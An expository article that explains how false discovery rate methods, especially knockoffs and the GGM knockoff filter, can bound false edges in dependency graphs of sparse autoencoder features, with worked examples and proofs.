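# Controlling false edges in dependency graphs of neural network features: do knockoff guarantees carry over?

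## What is a feature dependency graph, and when is an edge false?

A feature dependency graph shows statistical relations between features inside a neural network. Features are patterns that researchers extract from the network's internal numbers and can often describe in a few words, such as "percentage sign" or "adverb of frequency". Each node in the graph is a feature, and an edge, a line between two nodes, means that the two features depend on each other in some stated sense. Thousands of features give millions or billions of possible edges, and chance alone makes many unrelated pairs look related. Statisticians face the same problem with genetic and economic data, and they have procedures that bound the expected share of false edges. Knockoffs are one family of these procedures, and they compare each variable with an artificial copy of it. The bounds depend on assumptions about the data,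 and training a language model does not ensure that its features satisfy them.

### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a vector of numbers (512 in Pythia-70m, a small research model). The individual numbers are hard to interpret because the same one may be large in unrelated contexts, so researchers look for directions in the space of activations instead. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

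*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) describes the SAE in two steps. An encoder maps the activation h to z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), a list of non-negative numbers, most of which the function σ sets to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Training minimizes the squared distance between h and ĥ, while a penalty or a hard limit keeps the number of non-zero entries in z low. Each column of W_dec is one direction of the dictionary. A feature is one such direction together with the matching entry of z, which gives the feature's activation value on each input.

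Most of these values are zero. In their main experiments on GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues used dictionaries of 16,384 features and allowed 64 to be active on any token, so the average feature is zero on about 99.6% of tokens. SAEs for larger models have 131,072 features or more.

### Direct and indirect dependence

Suppose feature A is active in legal documents, B on the names of courts and C on section numbers, and the model computes B and C partly from A, which sits in an early layer. Out of 1,000 passages, 100 are legal. B and C are each active in half of the legal passages and a tenth of the other 900, independently of each other within each group. They are therefore active together in 25 + 9 = 34 passages. Each is active in 140 passages overall, so if they were unrelated, they would be active together in only about 20. B and C are thus marginally dependent, meaning that knowing B is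 active makes C more likely. But they are conditionally independent given A, because once we know whether a passage is legal, B gives no further information about C.

A graph of marginal dependence joins all three pairs. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) describes graphs of this type, built by counting how often two features are present in the same sentence, paragraph or chapter and keeping each node's strongest neighbours. The edge between B and C is a correct record of co-occurrence and misleads only a reader who takes it for a direct link. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) also object that raw co-activation does not separate features that jointly represent one thing from features whose subjects merely appear in the same texts, and that features that fire everywhere co-occur with everything.

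A conditional graph is meant to remove indirect links. It has an edge between two features exactly when they remain dependent given all the other features in the graph. From here on, "edge" means this kind of edge unless stated otherwise. A reported edge is false when the two features are conditionally independent given the rest.

The best-understood graph of this kind is the Gaussian graphical model. Li and Maathuis (2021), in *GGM knockoff filter*, define it for variables that follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions, with the edge rule just given. Everything about such a graph is contained in the precision matrix Θ, the inverse of the covariance matrix. The reason is visible in the formula for the density. With means of zero, it is proportional to

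exp(−½ Σᵢⱼ Θᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ),

and a given pair xᵢ and xⱼ meet only in the terms that carry Θᵢⱼ. If that entry is zero, the density splits into one factor without xⱼ and another without xᵢ. Hold the remaining variables fixed, and a density that splits this way is the density of two independent variables. If the entry is not zero, no such split exists. A zero in the precision matrix therefore means a missing edge, and a missing edge means a zero.

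In a Gaussian version of the legal example, let A have variance 1, and let B and C each equal A plus their own independent noise of variance 1. The covariance matrix has rows (1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2). It has no zeros, and the correlation between B and C is 0.5. Its inverse has rows (3, −1, −1), (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1). The entry for B and C is now zero, so the edge between them disappears, while A keeps its edges to both.

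The methods use two equivalent interpretations of these entries. *Fast and Consistent Structure Learning in Graphical Models via Approximate Cross-Validation* (Lyu, Kolar and Aragam, 2026) uses the partial correlation, −Θᵢⱼ/√(ΘᵢᵢΘⱼⱼ), which is the correlation between two variables after linear adjustment for all the others. Here it is about 0.58 for A and B and zero for B and C. Li and Maathuis use regressions. The best prediction of B from A and C is A itself, with a coefficient of zero on C. In general, a pair has no edge exactly when each variable has a zero coefficient in the prediction of the other. Nodewise regression uses this fact to build the whole graph, with one regression per node.

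Lyu and colleagues warn that when data are not Gaussian, the zeros of the precision matrix need not match conditional independence unless further assumptions hold. A zero then means only that no linear relation remains.

Whether an edge is false also depends on which nodes the graph contains. If A is removed from the example, the precision matrix of B and C has off-diagonal entries of −1/3, so the edge between them is now true. A dictionary that lacks a feature for legal text would produce this graph, and more data would not remove the edge.

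### How many edges chance produces

A dictionary of p features has p(p − 1)/2 pairs, or about 8.6 billion for 131,072 features. Testing each pair at the customary 5% level adds a false edge for about one unrelated pair in twenty. Even if no true edges existed, the graph would still have about 430 million edges.

Even if every feature had ten real neighbours, making 655,360 true edges, and the tests found all of them, about 99.8% of the reported edges would still be false.

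The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each pair must then have a p-value below about 6 × 10⁻¹². The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the pair had no edge. A Gaussian test statistic would have to be nearly seven standard errors from zero to meet this threshold. The correction keeps the chance of any false edge in the graph below 5%, but it discards many real but weak edges, and most users of a large graph do not need such a strict guarantee.

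### Bounding the share of false edges

A milder requirement limits the proportion of reported edges that are false. If a graph has 20 reported edges and 3 of them are false, its false discovery proportion (FDP) is 3/20, or 0.15. A graph with no reported edges has an FDP of zero by convention. Nobody can compute the FDP on real data, because nobody knows which edges are false. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected FDP over repeated data sets from the same source. For example, if four data sets gave FDPs of 0.15, 0, 0.05 and 0.20, their average would be 0.10, and the FDR is the value this average approaches as the number of data sets grows. The analyst chooses a nominal level q, say 0.1, and wants a procedure whose FDR is at most q. A procedure that never reports any edges would meet this requirement, so a procedure also needs power, which is the expected share of the true edges that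 it finds.

The Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure of 1995 is the standard method. It sorts the p-values of all m pairs from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most qk/m. It then reports the k pairs with the smallest p-values.

Suppose the rule reports 600,000 edges out of 8.6 billion pairs at q = 0.1. The cutoff is then 0.1 × 600,000 / 8.6 billion, or about 7 in a million. If all 8.6 billion pairs were unrelated, about 60,000 would have p-values below this cutoff by chance, which is a tenth of the number of reported edges. The cutoff is about a million times looser than Bonferroni's.

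This argument treats the cutoff as fixed, but the procedure computes it from the same data, so dependence between the tests matters. BH controls the FDR when the p-values are independent or satisfy a particular form of positive dependence. Tests of edges are not independent, because pairs with a common feature share its values and all pairs use the same text. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) shows that the bound can fail for two-sided tests on correlated Gaussian statistics, where many statisticians had believed for twenty years that it held. The AI model GPT-5.6 Pro produced the proof. In the counterexample, a single hidden factor moves the unrelated variables one way and the real signals the other, and the FDR exceeds 0.0104 at a nominal level of 0.01.

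That excess is tiny, but larger ones are possible. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) constructs Gaussian examples that push the FDR arbitrarily close to 0.121 at q = 0.10 and to 0.0136 at q = 0.01. A version of BH that controls the FDR under any dependence divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 23.5 for 8.6 billion pairs. An analyst who wants to keep the FDR at 0.1 therefore has to run BH at roughly 0.004, which reduces power.

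For someone with a single graph, how far its FDP falls from the average probably matters more than these violations. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, simulated 10,000 tests, of which 90% had no effect, at a nominal level of 0.1. With independent noise, the FDP averaged about 0.09 with a standard deviation near 0.011. With correlations of typical size 0.1, the average stayed at 0.09, but the standard deviation rose to about 0.05. An analyst could therefore follow the procedure correctly and still get a graph in which 15% or 20% of the edges are false. Sun's theory covers cases where BH rejects a fixed fraction of all hypotheses. A feature graph that keeps 600,000 of 8.6 billion pairs is far from that case, so the simulation suggests that the FDP will vary around its average but doesn't predict by how much.

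### What an edge can claim

The FDR is an average over repeated data sets. For a feature graph, the text changes from one data set to the next, while the language model and the dictionary stay fixed. A valid FDR bound therefore applies only to the claim that two features of this SAE are dependent, given the other features, in the source of text that was sampled. It does not cover either of two stronger claims that readers of a feature graph often want to make.

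One is that the dependence would survive retraining the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its counterpart in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction). In an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared.

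Results vary widely with the training set-up. Across 96 SAEs on GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that a feature reappeared in another run with an average probability of about 0.75, though most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on Pythia-70m at each of three sparsity settings. When 64 features could be active per token, 64% of the features recurred in both other runs. This fell to 56% at 128 active features and 3% at 256, though nearly four in five features at the 256 setting hardly fired at all.

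An edge can recur only if both of its nodes do. If 30% of features recur and the two nodes recur independently, both nodes will recur for 9% of edges. The real figure may well be higher, because the stable features in the GPT-2 experiments fired more than twice as often as the unstable ones, and a test has more data on features that fire more often. Even when both nodes recur, the edge may not, because it is conditional on the other features, and those change too, as when A dropped out of the legal example.

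The other claim is that one feature influences another in the model's computation. Observed activations alone cannot establish this. Two features of the same SAE are read off the same activation, so on a given token neither can act on the other, however strong the edge between them; influence has to pass through later layers. The direct way to test for influence is to intervene. Gerasimov and colleagues removed chosen features from GPT-2's activations and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Removing stable features worsened predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Bhalla and colleagues shifted activations in Llama 3.1 8B from the average for "Wednesday" towards the average for "Thursday", and the probabilities of the model's output words changed smoothly. Both experiments connect internal directions to the output. Supporting an edge between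 two features would require changing the earlier one and recording the value of the later one.

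## How do knockoffs limit false selections for a single target?

Finding the edges of one node is a variable selection problem. The node's feature is the target, Y, and the other features are the candidate predictors, X₁ to Xₚ. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) call a predictor null when Y is independent of it given all the other predictors, which is also the condition for a missing edge. The analyst wants a list of predictors with an FDR of at most q. A bound for the whole graph takes a further step, because it must cover all the nodes' lists together.

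Unlike BH, knockoffs need neither p-values nor a particular form of dependence between the tests. The analyst makes an artificial copy of each predictor, with the same relations to the other predictors but no link of its own to Y, and counts how often a copy looks more important than its original. This count gives an estimate of how many nulls are on the list. The procedure has five steps:

1. Build a knockoff X̃ⱼ for every predictor Xⱼ without using Y.
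2. Fit one model of Y on all 2p variables, originals and knockoffs together.
3. Compute Wⱼ = Zⱼ − Z̃ⱼ, where Zⱼ is the importance of the original in the fitted model and Z̃ⱼ is that of its knockoff.
4. Calculate a threshold T from the W values.
5. Select every predictor with Wⱼ ≥ T.

The usual model in step 2 is the lasso, a linear regression whose penalty on coefficient size sets many coefficients to exactly zero. A variable's importance is then the absolute value of its coefficient. A large positive W means that the original is much more important than its knockoff, which is evidence of an edge. A negative W means that the knockoff is more important.

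### Why a shuffled copy is not enough

Shuffling a predictor's values across the observations would be a simpler way to make a copy, but it can lead to false selections. In the Gaussian version of the legal example, B and C each equal A plus noise. If C is the target, A is a true neighbour and B is null, even though B is correlated with C. A shuffled copy of B has no correlation with C, so B would look more important than its copy in almost every data set and be selected.

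Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, compared knockoffs with shuffled copies of the predictors in a simulation with 300 observations and 100 predictors, 30 of which affected the response. Every pair of predictors had a correlation of 0.3. At a target FDR of q = 0.2, shuffled copies gave an FDR of 45.61%, and knockoffs gave 12.29%.

A good copy of B must keep B's correlation with A. The swap property generalizes this requirement. Exchanging any set of predictors with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all 2p variables unchanged. With three predictors, for example, the list (X₁, X̃₂, X̃₃, X̃₁, X₂, X₃) must have the same distribution as (X₁, X₂, X₃, X̃₁, X̃₂, X̃₃). Knockoffs must also carry no information about Y beyond what the originals carry, which is guaranteed if the analyst builds them without looking at Y.

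### The formula for Gaussian knockoffs

Suppose the predictors are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The swap property holds if originals and knockoffs together are Gaussian with mean zero and the covariance matrix

G = [ Σ, Σ − D ; Σ − D, Σ ],

where the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks and D is a diagonal matrix with entries s₁, …, sₚ. Since D is zero off the diagonal, X̃ⱼ has the same covariance with every other predictor as Xⱼ has. Only the covariance between Xⱼ and its own knockoff is special: it is lower than the variance of Xⱼ by sⱼ. To produce such knockoffs, the analyst takes each observation X and draws X̃ from a Gaussian distribution with

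mean X − DΣ⁻¹X and covariance 2D − DΣ⁻¹D.

In the legal example with target C, the covariance matrix of A and B has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). One permissible choice of D has the entries 2/3 and 1. The formula then gives

B̃ = A + e and Ã = (2B − A + 2e)/3,

where e is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1. The knockoff of B is A plus independent noise, which is exactly how B itself arose. It therefore has the same correlation with C as B does, 0.5. The correlation of A with C is about 0.71, while that of its knockoff is only about 0.24. Even a crude measure of importance, the absolute correlation with C, would thus tend to give A a positive W and would favour neither B nor its knockoff.

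The entries of D determine how much each knockoff differs from its original. If sⱼ is zero, the knockoff is an exact copy, Wⱼ is zero and the method can never select Xⱼ. Larger entries give more power, but G is a valid covariance matrix only if D has no negative entries and 2Σ − D has no negative eigenvalues. Strong correlations between predictors therefore limit how large the entries can be. For two predictors with variance 1, correlation ρ and equal entries in D, the largest possible entry is 2(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9 this is 0.2, so each knockoff has a correlation of at least 0.8 with its original. At ρ = 0.99, the correlation is at least 0.98, and the two are hard to distinguish using the data.

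Barber and Candès offer two ways to choose D. The equicorrelated method scales all predictors to variance 1 and gives them all the same entry, the smaller of 1 and twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. It is fast, but a single pair of near-duplicates lowers the entry for every predictor. The other method uses optimization to minimize the average correlation between predictors and their knockoffs. In a genetic data set with 71,145 predictors, Candès and colleagues obtained an average entry of 0.08 with the equicorrelated method and 0.57 with an approximate version of the optimization. A poor choice of D reduces power, but the FDR bound still holds.

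### Fixed-X and model-X knockoffs

The original method of Barber and Candès, now known as fixed-X knockoffs, treats the observed predictor values as fixed numbers and makes its assumptions about the target. The target must be a linear combination of the predictors plus independent Gaussian noise of constant variance, and a predictor is null if its coefficient is zero. The knockoffs have to reproduce the covariances in the sample exactly. If X is the table of data with n rows and p columns, then

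X̃ᵀX̃ = XᵀX and XᵀX̃ = XᵀX − D.

These knockoffs require p new directions at right angles to the p original columns, so n must be at least 2p. For a dictionary of 131,072 features, the minimum is about 262,000 observations. When n lies between p and 2p, Barber and Candès estimate the noise level and add simulated observations, which makes the guarantee approximate. With fixed-X knockoffs, the W values may also use the data only through inner products between columns. This rules out the standard practice of tuning the lasso penalty by cross-validation, which tests each setting on held-out data.

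Model-X knockoffs, which Candès and colleagues introduced, allow the target to depend on the predictors in any way and n to be smaller than p, but the analyst must know the joint distribution of the predictors. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2019) bounds the rise in the FDR when the analyst has only an estimate of that distribution. The analyst can use any learning algorithm to compute the importances. They may even fit both a lasso and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and keep whichever predicts better, as long as every step of the fitting treats originals and knockoffs the same way.

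Model-X knockoffs can also differ more from their originals than fixed-X knockoffs can, because fixed-X knockoffs have to match the chance correlations in the sample, which are present even when the predictors are independent. Candès and colleagues report that, with 3,000 observations of 1,000 independent predictors, the sample correlation between a predictor and its equicorrelated fixed-X knockoff was about 0.65. For model-X knockoffs, the average absolute correlation was about 0.015.

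Because model-X knockoffs are random draws, a second run on the same data can give a different list. Candès and colleagues searched for genetic variants related to Crohn's disease in data from 4,913 people, using q = 0.1 and ten sets of knockoffs. A run selected 18 groups of variants on average, twice as many as the original analysis of these data found, but 38 groups appeared in at least one run and only five appeared in all ten. The theory bounds the expected share of false selections in each run, but it doesn't identify which of the 38 groups are false.

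### Why the signs of null variables are coin flips

If Xⱼ is null, swapping its column with its knockoff's column leaves the joint distribution of predictors, knockoffs and target unchanged. The predictors and knockoffs keep the same joint distribution by the swap property. Given the other predictors, the target's distribution does not depend on Xⱼ, so putting a knockoff value in its place makes no difference.

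However, the exchange swaps the two importances, which turns Wⱼ into −Wⱼ and leaves all other W values unchanged. Two results that differ only in the sign of Wⱼ, say 3 and −3, must therefore be equally likely. The same argument works for any set of nulls at once, so given the absolute values of all the W's, the signs of the nulls' W's are independent fair coin flips. The argument fails for a true neighbour, because replacing it with its knockoff destroys its link to the target.

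This argument holds however strongly the predictors correlate with each other, which is the main advantage over BH. The fitted model doesn't have to be correct either. A bad model reduces power, since true neighbours then get small W values of either sign, but the sign of each null's W is still equally likely to be positive or negative.

### The knockoff+ threshold

Consider selecting every predictor with W ≥ t for some positive t. The false selections are the nulls in this group. Because null signs are fair, there are on average equally many nulls with W ≤ −t. Counting all predictors with W ≤ −t therefore gives an estimate of the number of false selections, and on average it is too high if anything, since a few true neighbours may be among them. Dividing by the number of selected predictors gives an estimate of the FDP. The knockoff+ rule of Barber and Candès adds 1 to the count and uses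 the lowest threshold at which the result is acceptable:

T = min { t : (1 + #{j : Wⱼ ≤ −t}) / #{j : Wⱼ ≥ t} ≤ q }.

Here # means "the number of", and t ranges over the non-zero absolute values of the W's. If no t satisfies the condition, the rule selects nothing.

Suppose that twelve predictors have the W values 5.1, 4.7, 4.0, 3.6, 3.1, 2.8, 2.2, −1.9, 1.7, −1.2, 0.9 and −0.6, and that q = 0.2. The search starts at the smallest absolute value:

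| t | Number with W ≥ t | Number with W ≤ −t | Estimated FDP, with the added 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9 | 3 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| 1.2 | 8 | 2 | 3/8 = 0.38 |
| 1.7 | 8 | 1 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 1.9 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| 2.2 | 7 | 0 | 1/7 = 0.14 |

The first value at or below 0.2 is at t = 2.2, so the threshold is 2.2 and the rule selects seven predictors.

To see why the FDR is at most q, let V⁺ be the number of nulls with W ≥ T and V⁻ the number with W ≤ −T. If the rule selects R predictors, then

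FDP = V⁺/R = (1 + V⁻)/R × V⁺/(1 + V⁻) ≤ q × V⁺/(1 + V⁻).

The inequality holds because V⁻ is at most the number of all predictors with W ≤ −T, and the threshold T is chosen so that (1 + that number)/R is at most q. We must still show that V⁺/(1 + V⁻) is at most 1 on average.

If the threshold doesn't depend on the signs, the signs of the nulls behave like independent fair coin flips, so we can calculate the average ratio of positive nulls to one plus the number of negative nulls. With two nulls, both signs are positive with probability 1/4, which gives a ratio of 2. The signs differ with probability 1/2, which gives a ratio of 1/2, and two negative signs give 0. The average is 0.75. With N nulls it is 1 − 2⁻ᴺ, which is always below 1. Without the added 1 in the denominator, two positive signs would mean dividing by zero.

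The actual threshold depends on the signs, so Barber and Candès treat the search for it as a process in time. As t rises, predictors drop out in order of increasing absolute value, and the search stops as soon as the estimated FDP is at most q. Suppose three positive and two negative nulls remain, so the ratio is 3/(1 + 2) = 1. The next null to drop out is positive with probability 3/5, which changes the ratio to 2/3, or negative with probability 2/5, which changes it to 3/2, so the average is still 1. On average, the ratio never rises from one step to the next, and by a standard theorem on random processes, no stopping rule that uses only past information can raise its average. The FDR is therefore at most q for any finite sample size that the method permits.

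In simulations, knockoffs can provide this protection without losing power. Barber and Candès generated 3,000 observations of 1,000 predictors, 30 of them real, and used q = 0.2. Knockoff+ had an FDR of 15% and found 62% of the real predictors. BH had an FDR of 19% and found 49%, and the version of BH that is valid under any dependence found 19%. The lasso probably explains much of the advantage, because it uses the fact that most coefficients are zero, while the p-values in BH do not.

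### Why knockoff+ selects at least 1/q variables or none

The numerator in the knockoff+ rule is at least 1, so the ratio can fall to q only if at least 1/q predictors have W ≥ t. That means five predictors at q = 0.2, ten at q = 0.1 and 100 at q = 0.01. In the example above, the lowest ratio at any threshold is 1/7, or about 0.14, so the rule selects nothing at q = 0.1. It would still select nothing if the seven largest W values were a thousand times larger, because the size of a W only affects its place in the order. The evidence that a predictor is not null comes from the sign of its W, which is positive half the time for a null predictor.

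This is a serious limit for a feature with few neighbours. Suppose it has five neighbours and q = 0.1. Any non-empty list has at least ten entries, so at least half are false. Since the FDP can average at most 0.1, the rule can produce a non-empty list in at most one in five data sets. Its power is therefore at most 0.2, however strong the five dependences are.

Luo, Fithian and Lei (2022), in *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration*, call this the threshold phenomenon. In their simulated trials of 1,000 drugs, ten of which had an effect, knockoffs were far more powerful than BH at q = 0.2 but failed at lower levels. Their remedy, calibrated knockoffs, keeps every variable that ordinary knockoffs select and separately tests variables they missed. The cutoffs for these tests use the part of the permitted FDR that ordinary knockoffs leave unused. The method needs the same assumptions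 but takes longer to compute. In the drug simulation, calibrated knockoffs outperformed both BH and ordinary knockoffs.

Leaving out the added 1 would also remove the minimum. The example would then have eight selections at q = 0.2 and seven at q = 0.1. But this plain knockoff rule bounds only a modified FDR, the expected value of V⁺/(R + 1/q), which is much smaller than the FDR when the list is short. In Barber and Candès's simulations with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring predictors, the plain rule typically made fewer than five selections and had an FDR of 26.67% at a nominal level of 20%.

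### What the proof assumes

- In the model-X version, the observations are independent draws from a single distribution, and the analyst knows the joint distribution of the predictors well enough to build knockoffs with the exact swap property.
- In the fixed-X version, the target is linear in the predictors with independent Gaussian noise of constant variance, no predictor is an exact linear combination of the others, and n is at least 2p.
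- The analyst builds the knockoffs without using the target.
- Exchanging a predictor with its knockoff reverses the sign of its W and changes no other W. Fixed-X knockoffs also require that W use only inner products between columns.
- The analyst does not try several versions of the procedure and report the one with the most selections, which, as Li and Maathuis point out, forfeits control of the FDR.

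## How is the guarantee extended to a whole graph?

The knockoff procedure for a single target gives a list of neighbours for one node. Nodewise regression covers the whole graph by repeating the procedure with each of the p variables as the target and the other p − 1 as predictors. Every pair of variables i and j is therefore tested twice, once with i as the target and once with j. In a Gaussian graphical model, the two true coefficients are either both zero or both non-zero, but estimates from a finite sample can disagree. The AND rule joins two nodes only if each is on the other's list. The OR rule joins them if at least one is on the other's list, so it gives at least as many edges as the AND rule from the same lists.

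### Why control at each node is not enough

Even if every node's list has an FDR of at most q, the merged graph's FDR can be much higher. Li and Maathuis show this with an extreme example, given here for 20 variables. The variables are all independent, so the true graph has no edges. A procedure arranges them in a ring, ignores the data, picks one of the 20 adjacent pairs at random and reports it as an edge. Each node belongs to two of the 20 pairs, so it is in the chosen pair with probability 0.1. When it is, its list has one entry, which is false, so its FDP is 1. Otherwise its list is empty and its FDP is 0. The FDR at every node is therefore 0.1. But the graph always has exactly one edge, which is false, so its FDR is 1.

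The same thing happens on a smaller scale with sensible procedures. Deng and Fu (2025), in *Group Competition Test*, consider two independent lists, each selected from nine real variables and two nulls by the knockoff+ rule at q = 0.1. The real variables always have positive W values and rank above the nulls. If the higher-ranked null has a negative W, the best available ratio is 1/9, which is above q, so the list is empty. If it has a positive W, the list has 10 or 11 entries, of which one or two are false. Each list has an FDR of about 0.07, but the combined list has an FDR of about 0.106. The combined FDR is higher because an empty list counts as an FDP of zero, and a single list is empty half the time, while the combined list is empty only a quarter of the time.

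When the lists depend on each other, the excess can grow with their number. Deng and Fu prove that a correction must be at least of order log d to protect the union of d such lists under every form of dependence. The lists of a graph do depend on each other, because all p regressions use the same data.

Running every node at level q/p controls the graph's FDR under the OR rule, but only because the graph is always empty. The graph's FDP is at most the sum of the FDPs of the p lists, since each false edge comes from at least one list and the graph has at least as many edges as any list has entries. If each list has an FDR of at most q/p, the graph's FDR is therefore at most q. But with 200 nodes and q = 0.2, each node runs at level 0.001. At that level, the knockoff+ rule needs at least 1/0.001 = 1,000 selections to select anything, and each node has only 199 candidates. Li and Maathuis point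 out that the same problem arises for any p and q, because the ratio in the rule can never fall below 1/(p − 1), which is greater than q/p.

### The GGM knockoff filter

Li and Maathuis's GGM knockoff filter computes the evidence node by node but chooses all the thresholds together. For each node i, it builds fixed-X knockoffs of the other p − 1 variables and regresses the node on the originals and knockoffs using an elastic net, which combines the lasso penalty with a penalty on squared coefficients. The resulting W values form column i of a p × p matrix with zeros on the diagonal. Each pair of nodes has two entries, one in each node's column.

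The coin-flip argument for a single target still holds within each column. It fails for the matrix as a whole because every column is computed from the same observations. In particular, the two entries for a pair of variables differ only in which variable is the target and which is the predictor, so their signs need not be independent. Pooling all the entries and applying the knockoff+ rule once would therefore have no proven guarantee.

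Suppose node i has the threshold Tᵢ. Its list contains every j whose entry in column i is at least Tᵢ. Let Nᵢ⁻ be the number of entries in that column at or below −Tᵢ, and let R be the number of edges in the merged graph. With the AND rule, the filter looks for the thresholds that give the most edges while satisfying

(a + Nᵢ⁻) / R ≤ 2q / (c_a p) for every node i.

Here (a, c_a) is either (1, 1.93) or (0.01, 102). With the OR rule, the right-hand side is half as large. If no thresholds satisfy the condition, the graph is empty. Because the numerator concerns a single node while the denominator counts edges in the whole graph, edges elsewhere can make the condition easier to meet for a node with a short list.

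The condition has the same right-hand side for every node, so only the node with the most negative entries beyond its threshold matters. The algorithm can therefore search over a single number m instead of trying every combination of p thresholds, which would take far too long. For each m, it gives every node the lowest threshold that leaves at most m negative entries beyond it, then checks the condition. It starts with the largest m that could work and counts down to zero. Most of the computing time goes into the p regressions, which can run in parallel.

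### Why the filter controls the FDR

Let Vᵢ⁺ and Vᵢ⁻ be the numbers of null entries in column i at or above Tᵢ and at or below −Tᵢ. Under the AND rule, a false edge needs a false entry in both of its columns, so the number of false edges is at most half the number of false entries. Hence

FDP ≤ ½ Σᵢ Vᵢ⁺/R = ½ Σᵢ [Vᵢ⁺/(a + Vᵢ⁻)] × [(a + Vᵢ⁻)/R] ≤ q/(c_a p) × Σᵢ Vᵢ⁺/(a + Vᵢ⁻).

The last step uses the condition on the thresholds and the fact that Vᵢ⁻ is at most Nᵢ⁻. If each of the p ratios Vᵢ⁺/(a + Vᵢ⁻) averages at most c_a, their sum averages at most c_a p, and the FDR is at most q. Averages add however strongly the columns depend on each other, so the proof needs fair signs only within each column.

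For a single target and a = 1, the average of this ratio was at most 1 because the search for the threshold used only past information. That argument does not apply here because each Tᵢ depends on the whole matrix, and the other columns may carry information about the signs in column i. Li and Maathuis therefore bound the average of the largest value the ratio takes at any threshold. Katsevich and Sabatti had already found the bound 1.93 for a = 1, in work on selecting variables and groups of variables at the same time. Li and Maathuis extended their calculation to other values of a and obtained 102 for a = 0.01.

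The second bound is large almost entirely because of the small denominator. If we go through the null entries of a column from the largest absolute value to the smallest, the ratio is the number of positive entries divided by 0.01 until the first negative entry appears. In a long series of fair coin flips, the average number of heads before the first tail is 1, so this initial run alone contributes about 100.

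Theorem 3.1 of their paper states that if the n observations are independent draws from a p-dimensional Gaussian distribution and n is at least 2p, the FDR of the reported graph is at most q. The bound holds for every such n, not just in the limit of large samples. The theorem relies on joint Gaussianity to ensure that every node is a linear function of the others plus independent Gaussian noise, which is the model that fixed-X knockoffs require.

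### The smallest graph the filter can report

The condition is easiest to satisfy when no column has a negative entry beyond its threshold. Then Nᵢ⁻ is zero for every node, and the condition becomes a/R ≤ 2q/(c_a p), or

R ≥ a · c_a · p / (2q).

The product a · c_a is 1.93 for the first pair of constants and 1.02 for the second. With 200 nodes and q = 0.2, any nonempty graph reported under the AND rule must therefore have at least 965 edges with the first pair and at least 510 with the second. These minimums double under the OR rule.

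The second pair of constants has the lower minimum, but a single negative entry beyond its column's threshold makes the requirement impossible to meet in a graph of 200 nodes. The second pair then requires 51,510 edges, and the graph has only 19,900 possible edges. The first pair requires 1,930 in the same case. Li and Maathuis keep both pairs because neither is always better.

A graph with R edges has an average of 2R/p neighbours per node, so the AND rule's minimum is an average of 1.02/q neighbours, or about 5 at q = 0.2 and about 10 at q = 0.1. A single-target analysis requires almost the same number of selections, 1/q, but for each node separately. The graph requirement applies only to the average, so a node with two neighbours can keep both edges if other nodes have enough neighbours.

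The filter is therefore unsuitable for very sparse graphs, as Li and Maathuis acknowledge. Suppose the true graph has 200 nodes and 300 edges. At q = 0.2, any nonempty graph the filter reports has at least 510 edges, so at least 41% of them (210 or more) are false. Since the FDP can average at most 0.2, the filter must report an empty graph in more than half of all data sets, no matter how strong the 300 dependences are.

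Dropping the a from the numerator removes the minimum, but the guarantee then covers only a modified FDR, which adds a · c_a · p/(2q) to the number of edges in the denominator. In a simulation with 20 independent variables, 200 observations and q = 0.2, this version did not control the ordinary FDR.

### Earlier methods for the whole graph

The classical alternative computes a p-value for each partial correlation and applies a multiple-testing procedure to all the pairs. It needs more observations than variables, because otherwise the sample covariance matrix has no inverse. It controls the FDR in finite samples when used with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, the version of BH that is valid under any dependence. Li and Maathuis knew of no other method that did so before theirs. *Probabilistic Graphical Models in Astronomy* (2026) still presents it as a standard way to choose edges, next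 to the Bonferroni correction. The procedure is stricter than BH. For the 19,900 pairs of 200 variables, it divides q by about 10.5, so an analyst who asks for 0.2 gets the edges that BH would report at 0.019. But it has no minimum graph size, so it can report a single strong edge.

In 2013, Liu proposed a method for data with more variables than observations. The distribution of its test statistic is known only in the limit of large samples, so its FDR control is guaranteed only in that limit and under further regularity conditions.

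Yu, Kaufmann and Lederer (2021), in *False Discovery Rates in Biological Networks*, also use knockoffs, but theirs imitate the partial correlations of unconnected nodes. They claim accurate control of the FDR for the whole graph. Li and Maathuis wrote that there was an issue with the proof in a 2019 preprint, but did not say where. The abstract of the published version repeats the claim. In Li and Maathuis's simulations, the method kept the FDR below the nominal level, which is encouraging but does not replace an undisputed proof for a reader who needs a guarantee.

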